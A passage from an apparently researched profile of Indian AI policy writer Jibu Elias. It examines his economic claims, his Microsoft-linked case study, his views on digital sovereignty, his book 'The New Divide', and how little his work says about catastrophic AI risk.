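The third claim is that AI would add $450–500 billion to India's GDP by 2025. The figure comes from an August 2020 NASSCOM forecast. According to Lokmat Times' *Data and AI may add $500bn to India's GDP by 2025* (2020), NASSCOM forecast that data and AI together "could" add that much, and that India needed coordinated action to get the full benefit. IndBiz, a government business site, still described the sum as "potential" value in *AI adoption will add $500 billion to GDP by 2025* (2022), despite the headline.

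*AI for All* had already used the number in its forecasts. Elias repeated it as a projection in the case study, when at least half of 2025 had passed. By then he could have looked for an estimate of what AI had actually added. The number is about a tenth of the $5 trillion economy the government was aiming for, and a contribution that large should have been visible in the national accounts.

His claim that 92% of Indian employees regularly use AI at work should also be treated with caution. The figure presumably comes from a survey of people in offices or large companies, since so many Indians work on farms or in informal jobs.

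### Microsoft's place in the case study

In the study, Elias discusses Microsoft, Stimson's partner in the fellowship. He cites the company's work with Apollo Hospitals and the state-owned telecoms company RailTel as evidence that private companies are serving national priorities. He mentions its cloud services as shared infrastructure, and its aim of training 10 million people in AI by 2030 as a sign of the investment India needs.

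There is no sign that Microsoft asked for any of this, and it would be hard to write a study of AI in India without including the company. But Elias reports no results from the hospital or telecoms projects, and he doesn't discuss what Microsoft gains from them or how hard it might be for a hospital to change supplier later. Both questions bear on the power of technology companies, which was the subject of his next book.

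### Digital sovereignty

In an interview with MIT Sloan Management Review, Elias said that shifting trade policies were influencing the RCC's strategy. He called digital sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the technology it depends on, "essential". The RCC was responding by favouring open-source tools, whose code anyone can use and change, and by building partnerships among developing countries. Elias also wanted students to ask why certain technologies dominate.

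Elias thought India's strength lay in building at scale, as it had with Aadhaar and UPI, rather than in competing on computing power or money. He saw AI as the next layer on top of those systems. This repeats the argument of *AI for All*, with more concern about foreign suppliers.

Open-source software reduces one kind of dependence, because a company abroad can't easily withdraw code that users already have, but it doesn't reduce dependence on foreign chips. The model that Elias presents in the case study as a step towards sovereignty was to be trained on processors from the American company Nvidia. The RCC has a similar problem, since Mozilla is American and the money for its first Indian grants came from the US government.

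### *The New Divide*

Context, an imprint of Westland, publishes *The New Divide: Power, Control and the Cost of AI*, according to the bookseller Champaca. Most of the available descriptions of the book are sales copy, which is a poor guide to Elias's exact views, but the extract in ThePrint is his own text.

According to the publisher's blurb, as reproduced by The Living Library, the book is about who benefits from AI and who loses. The blurb describes a few large companies gaining power, AI displacing workers on a large scale, and algorithms increasingly making decisions that people used to make for themselves. It also cites bias and environmental damage, and calls for regulation while there is still time. ET Edge's speaker profile, *Jibu Elias*, describes the book's subject as what happens when AI serves profit over people.

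Elias's literary agency, Siyahi, supports the part about work by saying that 1.7 million jobs have vanished since 2000 because of AI and automation, and that 375 million more are predicted to disappear by 2030. It gives no source for either figure. The first is probably from a 2019 study by Oxford Economics, which estimated how many manufacturing jobs industrial robots had displaced, so it has little to do with the kind of AI the book is about. The second looks like the top of a range, 75 million to 375 million, in a 2017 report by the consultancy McKinsey. That range was for workers who might have to change occupation by 2030, many of whom would find other work. If those are the sources, the agency has presented a forecast of people changing jobs as a forecast of jobs disappearing. The mistake may not be in the book, though, and Elias may not have written the agency's copy.

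According to Siyahi, the book also compares modern AI to the Mechanical Turk, an 18th-century machine that seemed to play chess but had a human player hidden inside, to question the line between human creativity and machine intelligence. The comparison suits the hidden labour behind AI, because companies pay large numbers of people to label data and correct answers for products that look automatic. It is a poor account of how AI produces its answers, because a chatbot, unlike the Turk, generates them without a person choosing each one.

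The sales copy emphasizes the idea that AI's intelligence is an illusion. The blurb describes AI systems as "driven more by prediction than true intelligence", and another bookseller, Beetle Book Shop, writes that people see thought where there is only "mathematical pattern". Developers do first train language models to predict text, but that sets no clear limit on what the models can do afterwards. By late 2026 such systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and finishing software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some people may still not call these systems intelligent, but that makes little difference to a programmer whose work they can do.

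The book's warning about jobs is stronger without this description, because if AI only appeared capable, employers would eventually notice and hire people back. In ThePrint, Elias is more careful and questions only how soon human-level AI will arrive, though that doubt also became harder to defend during 2026.

### Whether Elias changed his mind

Elias's critical book appears to have been under way before he wrote the optimistic case study, so the sharp difference between them doesn't suggest a simple change of mind. Siyahi's copy for the book contains the phrase "As we leave 2023 behind", so it probably dates from around the start of 2024. An earlier listing from the agency has a different subtitle, "AI, Ethics, and Global Inequities". The new one puts more weight on power, though publishers often have a say in subtitles.

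Much of the difference between the case study and the book comes from their subjects. The case study is about public programmes in India, while the book's main target seems to be Silicon Valley. Wanting the Indian government to subsidise chips and translation tools is consistent with worrying about what a few American companies do with theirs.

Two conflicts are harder to explain. Elias presents light-touch regulation as a strength in the case study, but regulation is "imperative" according to the blurb. In the NDTV article he treats better education as the answer to a changing job market, while Siyahi, in its copy, questions whether retraining will work for everyone. In both cases the more critical position comes from sales copy, which tends to be exaggerated. The chapters on regulation and work would show whether Elias has actually changed his views.

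### AI safety and catastrophic risk

Elias's profile at the Stimson Center describes him as working where policy, governance and AI safety meet, and mentions "risk mitigation". In his own writing, safety mostly means fairness, privacy, and being able to explain and answer for a system's decisions. The case study, for example, describes India's AI Safety Institute as a body that sets standards for explainability and accountability. On other dangers, it says only that open-source models are monitored for misuse.

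Neither his articles from 2023 to 2025 nor the MIT Sloan interview discusses the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control or help someone kill many people. The book's blurb asks what happens when "the tools we build begin to govern us" and urges readers to reclaim control before it is too late. This seems to refer to automated decisions and the companies behind them, although some AI safety researchers use similar language about human extinction.

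Elias's doubts about human-level AI would fit with giving catastrophic risk a low priority, but he does not draw that conclusion in any of these pieces, and they do not show that he dismisses the risk. He may have discussed it in the book or in a talk, and his entry in Mozilla's database, *Jibu Elias*, lists at least two further articles, one on governments' role in using AI for social progress and one on global AI ethics.
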